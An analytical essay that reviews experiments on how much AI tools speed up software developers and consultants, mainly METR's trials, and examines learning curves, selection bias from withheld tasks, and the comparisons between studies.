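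The exception largely disappeared after the paper came out, when a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down. Becker and colleagues report in a footnote that adding this developer's tasks moves the group's estimate from about a 25% speedup to about zero. They left the original chart unchanged to treat every developer's answers the same way, so it still shows the speedup.

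Even before the correction, one developer's result was weak evidence. That person might have had a repository better suited to AI, a better sense of when to use it, or luck in which tasks were randomly assigned to allow it. An estimate based on a handful of tasks is also extremely noisy. The trial's overall standard error implies that the logarithm of a single task's completion time typically differs from the regression's prediction by about 0.62. Even if AI slowed every developer by exactly 19%, that much variation would make about five of the 16 look faster with AI, and the largest apparent speedup would probably be 30% or more.

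METR found that four of the 16 developers were faster with AI. One of them, Quentin Anthony, trains AI models professionally and had a 38% speedup, according to The Decoder (2025). He worked on GPT-NeoX, software for training language models, and the paper lists five AI-allowed and five AI-disallowed tasks for that repository. With so few tasks, the 95% interval around a 38% speedup would run from about a 71% speedup to a 33% slowdown. His result may reflect real skill, but the best result among 16 people could be this large by chance.

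Gergely identifies Anthony as the developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. METR does not name that developer, and there are reasons to doubt the identification. The chart's estimate was about 25%, well short of 38%, though METR may have calculated the two figures differently. The Decoder also reports that Anthony prefers to connect to models directly instead of using AI built into an editor, which would be odd for one of the trial's heaviest Cursor users. Gergely also makes at least one clear mistake about experience, writing that 44% of the developers had never used Cursor when 44% had.

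Anthony doesn't attribute the slowdown to too little practice. In an interview with the newsletter Engineering Enablement, he said the trial was about "task-model fit, not developer aptitude". He uses AI for tasks where he expects it to do well, such as tests and documentation, and avoids it for specialised low-level code. If the model has not produced a working function in ten minutes, he writes it himself.

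These habits are also part of tool familiarity, and people presumably learn them by watching a model fail. So his explanation is more compatible with a learning curve than it first appears. But it is one person's account of his own success, and it suggests that the number of hours matters less than what someone notices during them.

### Basic skills and a high skill ceiling

The learning-curve objection combines two claims that need different evidence. Developers may have lacked basic skills that take a few hours to learn, such as giving the agent the right files. Or they may have known the basics but lacked judgement that takes months of regular use to develop.

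The data suggest that a shortage of basic AI skills was not the main cause. If each developer's first four AI-allowed tasks had produced the entire slowdown, and AI had no effect on speed after that, those tasks would have needed an average slowdown of nearly 50%. Leaving them out should then have brought the estimate close to zero. The remaining 75 AI-allowed tasks would be enough to put a 19% slowdown almost two standard errors above zero. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown with the early tasks removed, so this explanation looks unlikely, though not impossible.

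Other evidence also counts against inexperience as the cause. The slowdown persisted among developers who had used Cursor before and among those who kept a familiar editor. Becker and colleagues watched the recordings and thought the developers used Cursor about as well as METR's own staff, though the staff may not be especially skilled with it. One participant who had barely used agents before the trial thought the short training and some reading beforehand were plenty of preparation. The same developer thought custom rules and tools might be worth setting up for someone who used agents every day, but not for a few weekends of work.

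A slower kind of learning is much harder to rule out. The trial has almost no data on people with hundreds of hours of practice with coding agents, and the two developers known to have passed 50 hours with Cursor got opposite results. Rush conceded that people might pick up a long tail of skills only after hundreds of hours, and said the trial doesn't really address this. METR's later estimate for ten of the same developers can't settle the question either, because the models had also improved.

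Some eventual improvement still seems likely. Because AI was optional, better judgement about when to use it could have removed much of the slowdown, even if the developers' prompts had not improved.

But practice teaches people only if they can see their mistakes. A developer notices when the agent breaks a test and can learn to prevent it, but lost time is much harder to notice, as the participants' estimates after the trial showed. People who misjudge their speed that badly could use Cursor for hundreds of hours and keep choosing it for the wrong tasks, which might be why the slowdown stayed flat as their hours increased.

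Becker and colleagues list weak AI skills as a factor with an unclear effect and an unfamiliar editor as an unlikely cause of the slowdown. Both judgements seem right. Inexperience may have added to the slowdown, but the trial gives no positive evidence that it was the main cause.

### Losing the ability to work without AI

If a future trial finds a large speedup among heavy AI users, the cause may be that they have become less skilled at working without AI, a possibility Becker and colleagues raised. Rush made the same point in his reply to Willison and said he could relate to it.

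A hypothetical developer takes 100 minutes for a task without AI and 119 with it, a 19% slowdown. After a year of relying on AI, the developer still takes 119 minutes with it but now needs 130 without it. A trial would then show a speedup of about 8%, even though the developer is no faster with AI than before and is 30 minutes slower without it.

A loss of unaided skill can't explain the slowdown METR measured, because it would make developers slower without AI and so push the result toward a speedup. If some participants had already lost some skill, working with AI would compare even less favourably with how they used to work. The effect was probably small in early 2025, when most participants were new to Cursor, but METR can't check this because it has no record of how fast they worked before they began using AI.

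Skill decline weakens any argument that relies on practised users having larger speedups, including the one based on the developer with more than 50 hours. To tell improvement from decline, researchers need to know whether tasks came to take less time with AI or more time without it. METR's usual adjustment for task difficulty would not cleanly separate the two, because it relies on developers' forecasts of how long they would take without AI. Developers who know they have become slower will give longer forecasts, and the adjustment will treat their tasks as harder. A later section describes designs that avoid this problem.

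Even with perfect data, the right comparison would depend on the decision. A firm whose programmers already depend on AI would want to compare their work with AI to what they could do if they lost access to it. A developer deciding whether to start using AI should compare how fast they would work with it to how fast they work now, and count any later loss of skill as a disadvantage.

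## The late 2025 METR repeat and the tasks developers held back

In August 2025 METR began a second trial to track how AI's effect on developers was changing. It collected data on more than 800 tasks but did not get a reliable estimate from them. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a growing number of developers who refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

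The repeat had 57 developers, ten of them from the original 16, working in 143 repositories. They had a median of ten years' experience. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. It again randomized individual tasks, but cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

### Two uncertain speedups

METR reports separate results for the returning and new developers. The table sets them beside the result of the first trial.

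| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Ten returning developers, late 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group clearly worked faster with AI. Chance could also easily produce the gap between the groups, which is about one standard error if these are 95% intervals like the one from the first trial. Averaging the two results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a speedup of about 6% and an interval from a 16% speedup to a 5% slowdown.

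Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, rightly objects to reports that the repeat showed an 18% productivity boost, which METR did not claim. The 18% comes from only ten developers and is a reduction in time, which would mean about 22% more output per hour. But Bowley overstates the selection problems by describing developers as so reliant on AI that they won't work without it. METR thinks these problems affected a minority of developers and tasks.

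The *Progress Report* (2026) also describes the result more confidently than METR's fuller account does. The report says the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models, though it warns that the method has become unreliable. The fuller account treats the same data as very weak evidence and cites conversations with participants as the basis for METR's belief that the speedup has grown.

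### Developers who stayed away

More developers than before told METR they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. When METR asked one participant from the first trial to return, the developer said they wanted to help but "really like using AI!"

The measured speedup was probably too small because the developers who expected the most from AI stayed away. If they were right about how much it helps them, the developers who remained gain less from AI than developers in general.

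The developers' expectations may be wrong, as they were in the first trial. But developers in that trial had some idea of which tasks suited AI, so strong enthusiasm is some evidence of a larger benefit, though poor evidence of its size.

A developer may also refuse because working without AI has become unpleasant. One new participant compared doing too much "the old fashioned way" to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. This reluctance comes from habit and could grow with practice even if the developer's speed with AI stayed the same.

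Tool familiarity can therefore affect who joins a trial as well as how much AI helps them. If the most practised users are the most likely to refuse, a trial may have plenty of data on people early in the learning curve but very little on people far along it. METR worries about a similar gap, because the missing developers probably include the most active adopters of AI.

The pay cut meant that developers gave up less money by holding back a task. If a task takes two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, being assigned to do it without AI would earn the developer an extra $900 at the new rate, compared with $2,700 at the old one. METR thinks selection increased mainly because developers expected more from AI, but that lower pay probably contributed. Lower pay may also have put off developers with well-paid alternatives, whatever they thought of AI, and it isn't clear which way that would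 move the result.

### Tasks developers never submitted

Among developers who did join, 30% to 50% said in METR's surveys that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to being "heavily biased" when choosing issues, and avoided those that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Developers held these tasks back before random assignment, so the comparison among submitted tasks can still be fair, even if it poorly represents the developers' work as a whole.

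In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, each would take two hours without AI. Developers submit 70 of them, and AI saves 4% of the time on those. They withhold the other 30, on which AI would save 60%.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 submitted | 140 | 134.4 | 4% |
| 30 withheld | 60 | 24 | 60% |
| All 100 | 200 | 158.4 | About 21% |

The speedup in the trial is 4%, but the true figure for all the work is about 21%. Of the 41.6 hours AI saves, 36 come from tasks developers held back from the trial. A larger sample of submitted tasks would make the 4% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 21%.

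The survey's "30% to 50%" is the share of developers who held back at least some tasks. The survey did not measure what share of tasks they withheld, so its figure is not comparable to the 30 withheld tasks above. If 40% of developers each held back one task in ten, and all developers had the same amount of work, only 4% of tasks would be missing. With the same savings as above, the true speedup would then be about 6%. Those developers would have to hold back three-quarters of their work for 30% of all tasks to be missing.

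The 60% saving in the example is also invented. The developer who avoided 20-hour issues expected AI to cut the time by 90%, but nobody timed those issues both with and without AI. If AI saved only 12% on the example's withheld tasks, the overall speedup would be 6.4%.

### Unfinished tasks and overlapping work

Some developers submitted a task, had it assigned to the AI-disallowed condition, and then did not complete it. One developer completed none of their AI-disallowed tasks. Unlike withholding a task, this happens after random assignment, so it can bias the comparison even among the tasks that METR accepted into the trial.

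In a hypothetical experiment, half the tasks in each condition would take an hour without AI and half would take three hours, and AI cuts the time for every task by 10%. The average is 120 minutes in the AI-disallowed condition and 108 minutes in the AI-allowed one. But if developers abandon two of every five long tasks when they can't use AI, the AI-disallowed tasks they finish average only 105 minutes. A simple comparison then shows a 3% slowdown, even though AI cut the time for every task by 10%.

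Adjusting for developers' forecasts would remove much of this bias if they had predicted which tasks would be long, but it would not help if they gave up on tasks that turned out to be harder than expected. In that case, the remaining AI-disallowed tasks would still look unusually quick relative to their forecasts, and the estimate would understate the speedup.

The developer who finished no AI-disallowed tasks also complicates the estimate, because their AI-allowed times can't be compared with their own AI-disallowed times. If the analysis has no separate baseline for each developer, it compares them with other people's AI-disallowed times instead. That could raise or lower the estimate, depending on whether the developer tends to be quick or slow relative to their own forecasts.

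Coding agents also made it harder to record time. Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and then struggled to report how long the first task had taken. For example, a task might take 100 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer might spend 20 minutes writing instructions and checking the result, with the agent running for 60 minutes in between. Recording all 80 minutes gives a 20% speedup, while recording only the developer's 20 minutes gives 80%.

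The right figure depends on the purpose. Someone waiting for one urgent fix waits the full 80 minutes, but a developer with plenty of other work has spent only 20 minutes on it. Even 20 minutes may be too low, since interruptions slow the other work. If that other work is an AI-disallowed task in the same trial, the interruptions could also lengthen its recorded time and make AI look better than it is. The bias from overlapping work could therefore go in either direction.

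Some developers also reported that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, including how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Extra tests written with AI would make the tool look slower than it would for identical work, while careless code would make it look faster. Others said agents had changed the kinds of tasks they attempted, so the time saved is a poor measure of how much they benefited.

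METR judged all these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks, and concluded that its estimate is probably a lower bound on AI's true effect. That seems a reasonable judgement about the likely direction of bias, but it doesn't show that AI saved these developers at least 4% or 18% of their time, because the confidence intervals for the submitted tasks still include slowdowns of up to 9%. The lower bound also depends on developers being right that AI would have helped more on the tasks they held back.

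### An outside reanalysis of the submitted tasks

METR published the data, so others can check whether AI helped more on the tasks where developers expected it to. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) first estimated a single effect for the whole sample and found a 6% speedup, the same as the weighted average of METR's two results.

TFD then grouped tasks by how much time developers had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save. The estimated speedup was 12% on tasks with predicted savings of at least 60 minutes and 5% on the others.

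The difference is in the direction METR suspected. If developers mostly withheld tasks with large expected savings, and those tasks resemble the submitted tasks with large expected savings, then the trial missed some of the work where AI helped most. But the difference is only 7 percentage points, and TFD did not calculate its uncertainty, so it could be due to chance.

TFD chose its 60-minute cutoff in a way that tends to exaggerate the gap. It first tried using the difference between the two forecasts directly, but switched to a cutoff after getting odd results. Some experimentation suggested that a higher cutoff gave a larger gap, and the aim was to lean toward larger speedups.

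A cutoff in minutes also favours long tasks. A task forecast to take ten hours without AI and nine with it counts as a large saving, but one forecast to drop from 50 minutes to five doesn't, even though the forecast speedups are 10% and 90%. A percentage cutoff would better test whether AI sped up the tasks that developers thought suited it best.

TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a model that combines the average effect with each person's departure from it. The largest individual speedup was 25%, which is modest given that some developers reported very high speedups. Those reports could still be right, because a model of this kind usually pulls individual estimates toward the average, especially when each person has few tasks, and developers with higher speedups may not have joined the study.

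With a rough allowance for the missing data, TFD calculates a speedup of about 20%. The calculation assumes that half the tasks and half the developers are missing. It gives the missing tasks an extra 7 percentage points of speedup (the gap between 5% and 12%) and the missing developers the top participant's 25% speedup. These values deliberately lean high, and TFD does not present the result as a best guess.

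The 20% figure would be a poor estimate. It assumes that half the data are missing, based on METR's survey, which did not measure the share of missing tasks, and it is unlikely that half of all developers match the best result among 57. Its closeness to the 21% in the hypothetical example above is not evidence for either figure, because both depend on assumed amounts of missing work.

We cannot tell from the submitted tasks how much time AI would have saved on the withheld ones. Developers submitted only tasks they were willing to risk doing without AI, and they withheld others to avoid that risk. Even a submitted task that they expected AI to speed up a lot may therefore differ from a withheld one. The 12% figure could be much too low for the withheld tasks, or about right if developers overestimated how much AI would help with them.

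### Why the change isn't a measure of learning

The results for the returning developers could reflect a learning curve. In early 2025, tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it. In the repeat, the ratio for the ten developers who came back was 0.82, about 31% lower. If the two estimates were independent, the difference would be slightly more than two standard errors, so random variation between tasks probably doesn't explain all of it.

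Learning alone could account for the whole fall. The invented worker in the first section cut the time for a task by 10% with every doubling of practice. At that rate, developers would need about 12 times as much practice as they had in early 2025 to produce this fall, such as roughly 460 hours instead of 40. Someone who used AI every day could get that much practice in less than a year. But better models alone could also account for the whole fall.

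The trials cannot separate these explanations, because models, tools, practice, pay and the choice of tasks all changed between them. If developers held back more of the tasks best suited to AI than in the first trial, the measured change is smaller than the true one. If they had also become slower at working without AI, that explains some of the apparent improvement.

The 19% slowdown is also an average over all 16 original developers, while the later figure covers only ten of them. If AI had slowed those ten less than the other six from the start, the later figure would look like an improvement even if AI's effect on their speed had not changed.

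One participant's recollections show that these changes overlapped closely even during the first trial. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* is by a developer who worked on the code for the online forum LessWrong. They could not remember whether they had used agents at all at the start, and thought the models released later that spring could do far more with less guidance. They also described a selection effect in the first trial, because they had held back tasks that felt important, daunting or open-ended. Some withholding had therefore already happened before the repeat, although METR saw much more of it there.

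Comparing the new recruits with the returning developers doesn't isolate the effect of practice either, because the two groups differed in their repositories as well as their history with METR. Becker and colleagues had expected AI to help more on small new projects, but the new recruits, who had more of these projects, had the smaller estimated speedup. The gap was only one standard error, so it isn't a reason to abandon that expectation.

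Comparing one small trial with another is also uncertain for a broader reason. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the first trial on the assumption that AI's effect varies between studies as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, a repeat could plausibly give anything from a 55% speedup to a 193% slowdown, even with no further progress in AI. The probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%.

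That range is probably too wide for the returning developers. Ten of the same people took part under a similar design, so their results should vary less than those of unrelated trials. Still, the reanalysis is a warning that the estimate can change because of differences in people and tasks, even without better models or more practice.

### Later METR results

By early December 2026, METR had published no further randomized trial comparing developers' work with and without AI. In May it published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the reported changes. The survey also asked about value rather than time, so its results can't be compared directly with the trials' time estimates.

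A newer experiment gives everyone the same task, so participants can't hold tasks back. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training.

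People using Fable 5 reached the eight-hour performance of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, a ratio of 1.8, or 45% less human time. Participants could not withhold the task, and nobody had to give up AI to take part. The comparison counts active human time, so it also excludes the hours an agent spends working alone.

Unlike the earlier trials, the pilot compares two models on one optimisation task and has no group working without AI. A large advantage for Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 therefore can't show how much either model would speed up a maintainer fixing bugs in familiar code.

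## Short trials on assigned tasks in programming, writing and consulting

Many early experiments on AI assistance gave every participant the same task, as METR did in its 2026 pilot, so participants could not withhold tasks from the study. But the researchers chose the task, usually a short one that participants had not seen before. They therefore lacked the task familiarity that probably contributed to the slowdown among METR's maintainers.

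### A toy web server

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot in May and June 2022, just before it became generally available. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub, which makes Copilot, or for its owner, Microsoft. The researchers hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot and a one-minute video about it. Both groups could search the web.

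Participants had to use JavaScript to write a simple HTTP server, a program that answers a browser's request for a page. The code only had to read a request as text and return the right response as text, without handling real network traffic. Participants started from a skeleton and finished when their code passed 12 automated tests, which they could read in advance. They earned $160 for finishing within half an hour and as little as $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

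Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a 55.8% reduction in time (95% confidence interval: 21% to 89%).

Only 35 people in each group completed the task and the survey, so the comparison leaves out ten people with Copilot and 15 without it. They dropped out after random assignment, which could bias the result, as with METR's unfinished tasks. If those who dropped out were mostly slow, the true speedup was probably larger, because more people dropped out without Copilot. But the difference in dropouts between the groups could easily be due to chance.

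Copilot users guessed afterwards that it had raised their productivity by 35% on average. They underestimated its effect, whereas METR's developers overestimated the effect of the AI tools they used. The group without Copilot also guessed 35% on average, after watching a one-minute demonstration. People seem to have learned little from an hour or two of real use about how much time they were saving.

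Most participants must have had little practice with Copilot, since it was not yet on general release. The trial therefore shows that people new to the tool can work much faster with it when the task suits it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, calls the 55% figure the most repeated productivity number in the material it covers, and finds that every later study of a broader population reported a smaller effect.

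### Why a small new task suits AI

The instructions for the toy server contained almost everything participants needed to know, so they could give them to an AI tool with little extra explanation. In contrast, the maintainers in METR's study often had to supply knowledge that nobody had written down.

People working without AI also started from scratch. They had to remember or look up the format of an HTTP response, which appears many times in a language model's training data. The finished program was short, and no maintainer could reject it for poor style or missing documentation. Peng and colleagues did not study code quality, and their payment scheme gave participants no reason to improve code that already passed the tests.

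The same person using the same AI tool can save very different amounts of time depending on the mix of work in a task. Suppose AI removes three-quarters of the time spent looking things up and writing standard code, and changes nothing else. If that work makes up 75% of a task, the task takes 56% less time. If it makes up 25%, the task takes 19% less time. Explaining the context and checking the output could then add 20% of the original time, in which case the second task would take 1% longer than it would without AI.

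Pooled results fit this account. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* puts the average gain at 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two are not clearly different from zero. However, the analysis combines only 14 productivity studies, nine of which measured how long tasks took, while the others counted code changes or lines of code. The setting accounts for only about 36% of the variation between results.

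### A larger task at Google

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) designed a task closer to daily work at Google than the toy server. They asked 96 Google software engineers to add a logging service to unfamiliar code, which came to 474 lines in ten files, and to update the tests. The engineers had all worked at Google for at least a year, so they knew its programming tools well.

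Half of the participants could use three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to the surrounding code, and one that edits code from a written instruction. The other half switched these features off.

Engineers took an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without it, a 16% speedup. The difference was statistically significant in the main analysis, which used the logarithm of time (p = 0.038). After controlling for seniority, daily coding hours and how often the engineers used AI, Paradis and colleagues estimated a 21% speedup, but the confidence interval ran from a 40% speedup to a 3% slowdown, so the result was no longer significant.

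This change is less important than it sounds, because it reflects a chance imbalance between the groups. In the AI group, 44% spent at least five hours a day coding, compared with 28% of the other group. Engineers who coded that much finished the task about 32% faster, which is 0.38 on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying 0.38 by the 16-point imbalance gives 0.06, which is the whole difference between the estimate of 0.30 (a 26% speedup) with controls for the task alone and the estimate of 0.24 with controls for the engineers. Removing the AI group's chance advantage moved the estimate from slightly over two standard errors above zero to slightly under two.

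The researchers trained everyone on the AI features for up to half an hour before random assignment. This made the groups more alike, but it also prevents the trial from measuring the effect of the training.

Paradis and colleagues tested whether people who already used AI more often gained more from it. They asked about 13 areas of work, such as debugging and writing documents, and counted those in which each engineer used AI more than once a week. The average was 3.3. Frequent users seemed to gain somewhat more, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.235). They call their hypothesis rejected, which is too strong, since they also say that the trial was too small to settle such questions. The count also covers AI tools in general, so it is a weak measure of practice with these three features.

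The two trials had different results on whether experienced programmers benefit more. Peng and colleagues found that each extra year of experience reduced the time saved by about eight minutes, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. At Google, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more than junior ones, but the difference was far from significant. In both trials, people who spent more hours a day coding appeared to benefit more.

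Paradis and colleagues think the speedup was smaller than in Peng's trial mainly because Google's engineers differ from freelancers on Upwork. That may be right, but the tools, the programming language and the task also differed, so comparing the two trials can't separate these causes.

### Habitual AI users in *Echoes of AI*

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger speedup than Peng's for people who habitually program with AI. The experiment ran mostly in late 2024 and had 151 participants, about 95% of them professional developers. Its main purpose was to test whether code written with AI is harder for the next person to change.

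In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application with or without AI. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned that code to new participants, who extended it without AI. Their median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56).

The evidence about speed with AI comes from the first phase, where the median time was 30.7% shorter for the 39 solutions written with AI than for the 37 written without it. Using a statistical model that adjusted for Java skill, Borg and colleagues estimated that habitual AI users finished in about 60% less time than people without AI, with a 95% interval from 31% to 77%. Their abstract and conclusion give 55.9%. They conclude that working effectively with AI is a valuable skill that developers can learn.

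That conclusion is plausible, but the first phase is weak evidence for it because the researchers did not randomly assign who used AI. The AI group included only people who had used AI assistants before, agreed that they used them habitually, and viewed them positively. Of the 449 people who signed up, 118 qualified, and the group without AI came from the other 331. Borg and colleagues chose this design because enthusiasts might have used AI even if told not to, and they warn that the first-phase results do not support causal claims.

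The entry rules also left almost no range of experience within the AI group. Borg and colleagues count as "habitual" only those who *strongly* agreed that they were habitual users, and these people produced 16 of the 39 solutions. The rest came from people who only agreed. The two groups therefore differ by one step on a five-point questionnaire scale, and nobody knows how many hours of practice that step represents.

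The 30.7% figure compares raw medians for everyone in the two groups, while the 60% figure is an adjusted average for the most habitual users, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of the benefit of practice. The statistical model also assumes that AI's effect gets steadily further from zero as habit increases, so some of the extra speedup for habitual users could come from that assumption.

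Habitual users also used Cursor more often, in seven of their 16 solutions compared with two of the other 23. A faster time could therefore be due to Cursor, more practice, or other traits of people who had already adopted Cursor by late 2024. People whom AI helps most are also more likely to become habitual users.

About half the participants took breaks, so the researchers replaced many of the recorded times with participants' estimates, to the nearest half hour. These estimates could favour AI if enthusiasts remember AI-assisted work as quicker than it was, a mistake METR's developers made. One person in the AI group did the same task twice, and the researchers counted the second, much smaller solution as a separate result. Only about a third of the people invited to either group submitted a valid solution, so the comparison also depends on who finished.

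Still, a real speedup would not be surprising in this setting. The application had about 2,500 lines of code, compared with an average of 1.1 million in METR's repositories, and many participants did not know its Java framework. One had not programmed in Java for 15 years and thought the job would have taken much longer without AI. That participant also said 30 years of programming experience helped them spot the AI's poor suggestions. Two others used AI only to learn how the application worked, then wrote all the code by hand. Of the 25 comments about trouble setting up the software, only one came from someone using AI.

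### Writing and consulting

Short trials of office work have also found large gains on assigned tasks. In 2023, Noy and Zhang found that AI improved performance on professional writing tasks and that less skilled participants gained the most. Like the toy server task, a short writing assignment usually contains most of the information needed to complete it.

In the most informative trial for tool familiarity, researchers randomly assigned some people to receive training. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues worked with Boston Consulting Group on the experiment, which involved 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's consulting staff below management level. They reported it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), which first appeared as a working paper in 2023.

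Each consultant first did a similar task without AI, to provide a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting. The overview was a set of videos and documents on how to use the model effectively.

About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing customers into groups and writing a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could produce good answers to these tasks from simple prompts.

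The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders held details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone simply gave it the instructions and documents.

| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
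|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendations | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence and persuasiveness, from 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 made the consultants faster and improved their work. On the brand case, it also made them faster, but more of them got the answer wrong. The share who answered correctly was 19 percentage points lower, averaged across the two AI groups, than in the group without AI. The paper's abstract describes this as "19% less likely", but relative to the 84% who were right without AI, the fall is about 23%.

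AI made the brand recommendations more persuasive even when they were wrong. The graders did not know the correct answer and scored only how clear, coherent and convincing the argument was. If a trial had measured only time and this kind of quality, AI would have appeared to help on both sets of tasks.

The researchers chose one set of tasks because GPT-4 did them well and the other because its answers would mislead people. So neither result, nor their average, shows how much AI would help in a consultant's ordinary week. GPT-4 is also more than three years old, and a current model's answers might well account for the details in the interviews.

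Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that consultants in the bottom half on the baseline task improved the most. The chart supporting this claim shows only people who had AI. Someone who does badly on one test will often score closer to average on the next, even without help, so part of the extra improvement may not be due to AI.

### What brief training changed

The difference between the two AI groups is stronger evidence than the comparison of habitual users in *Echoes of AI*, because the overview was randomly assigned.

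On the shoe tasks, access to GPT-4 alone raised quality by 1.31 points, and training added about 0.18 points. Access therefore accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the trained group's total gain. The gain from training was statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.014). When footwear design specialists regraded the answers, the gain was similar in size but only borderline significant.

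The training did not make people faster on these tasks. The trained consultants took about four minutes longer to reach the last task, though this could be chance. They may have spent the extra time writing longer prompts or improving the answers.

On the brand case, 60% of the trained consultants gave the correct answer, compared with 71% of those who had GPT-4 alone. This difference is less certain (p = 0.08), with a 95% interval from about 22 percentage points lower for the trained group to one point higher. The trained group also spent nearly five minutes less on the case, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

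The overview may have made consultants more willing to accept GPT-4's answers. A consultant who has just learned to get fluent, detailed answers may see less reason to reread the interview notes. The shorter times fit this explanation, but the trial did not separately vary how much people trusted the model.

The overview seems to have improved consultants' prompting but not their sense of when to distrust the AI's answer, which it may have made worse. So more training would not necessarily have improved METR's result. Teaching the developers to prompt better could have sped them up on suitable tasks, but it could also have encouraged them to use AI on tasks they would have finished sooner by hand.

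The benefit on the shoe tasks was also small compared with the differences between trials. If half an hour of instruction in Cursor had a similarly small effect, a somewhat better lesson probably wouldn't turn METR's 19% slowdown into anything like Peng's 56% speedup. This comparison is loose, since editing a large codebase with Cursor takes different skills from writing a marketing plan with GPT-4.

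Dell'Acqua and colleagues also asked participants about their earlier use of ChatGPT and familiarity with prompting. Adjusting for their answers barely changed the average effect of AI. This is expected under random assignment, and it doesn't show that experienced and inexperienced users gained equally.

### Learning a new library with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI saves programmers a lot of time on unfamiliar tasks that require them to learn something new. The tasks used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. Anthropic, which published an account of the study, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers. They had used Python at least weekly for more than a year and were somewhat familiar with AI coding tools, but none knew Trio.

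After a warm-up, the engineers wrote two features with the library, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, according to InfoQ (2026), but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was widest on questions about debugging.

The small time difference doesn't rule out a useful speedup, because a trial with 26 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. But the result shows that a small, unfamiliar, assigned task doesn't guarantee an effect as large as Peng's.

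The average also combines different ways of working. Participants who handed all the coding over to AI saved some time but learned less about the library. Those who asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions while writing the code themselves tended to understand more, but they may have lost some of the speedup because asking questions takes time.

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to AI but not the way people used it. Engineers who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able, so their better scores don't prove that this habit would help everyone equally. The difference in quiz scores between the groups with and without AI access is stronger evidence, because random assignment created those groups.

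This result matters for the learning curve because an engineer's first job with Trio should make the second easier by familiarizing them with the library. But if AI does part of the work that would have taught them, they may start the second job knowing less than a colleague who did the first by hand. Saving two minutes on the first job would then not be worth it if the engineer later lost ten minutes to a fault they didn't understand. The loss matters less if AI can find the fault for them, which the quiz did not test.

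Other studies of learning give mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a repeated finding that AI improves immediate performance but leaves people's later unaided ability unchanged or worse, depending on how they use it. The meta-analysis of programming studies pooled ten studies of learning and found a small average benefit of 0.14 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. The results depended heavily on whether students could use AI in the exam, so some of the studies measured performance with the tool rather than learning.

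### From a few hours to practised use

A two-hour trial can still measure how much AI helps practised users if it recruits people who already have experience with AI. But a larger speedup among them than among beginners would not show that practice caused the difference. The Google trial had this limitation when it compared frequent and infrequent AI users.

Researchers can randomly assign training within a short trial, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues did, but only in small amounts. At the learning rate of the invented worker in the first section, increasing practice from two hours to 200 hours would halve the time for an AI task, and a two-hour trial of beginners would miss all of that improvement.

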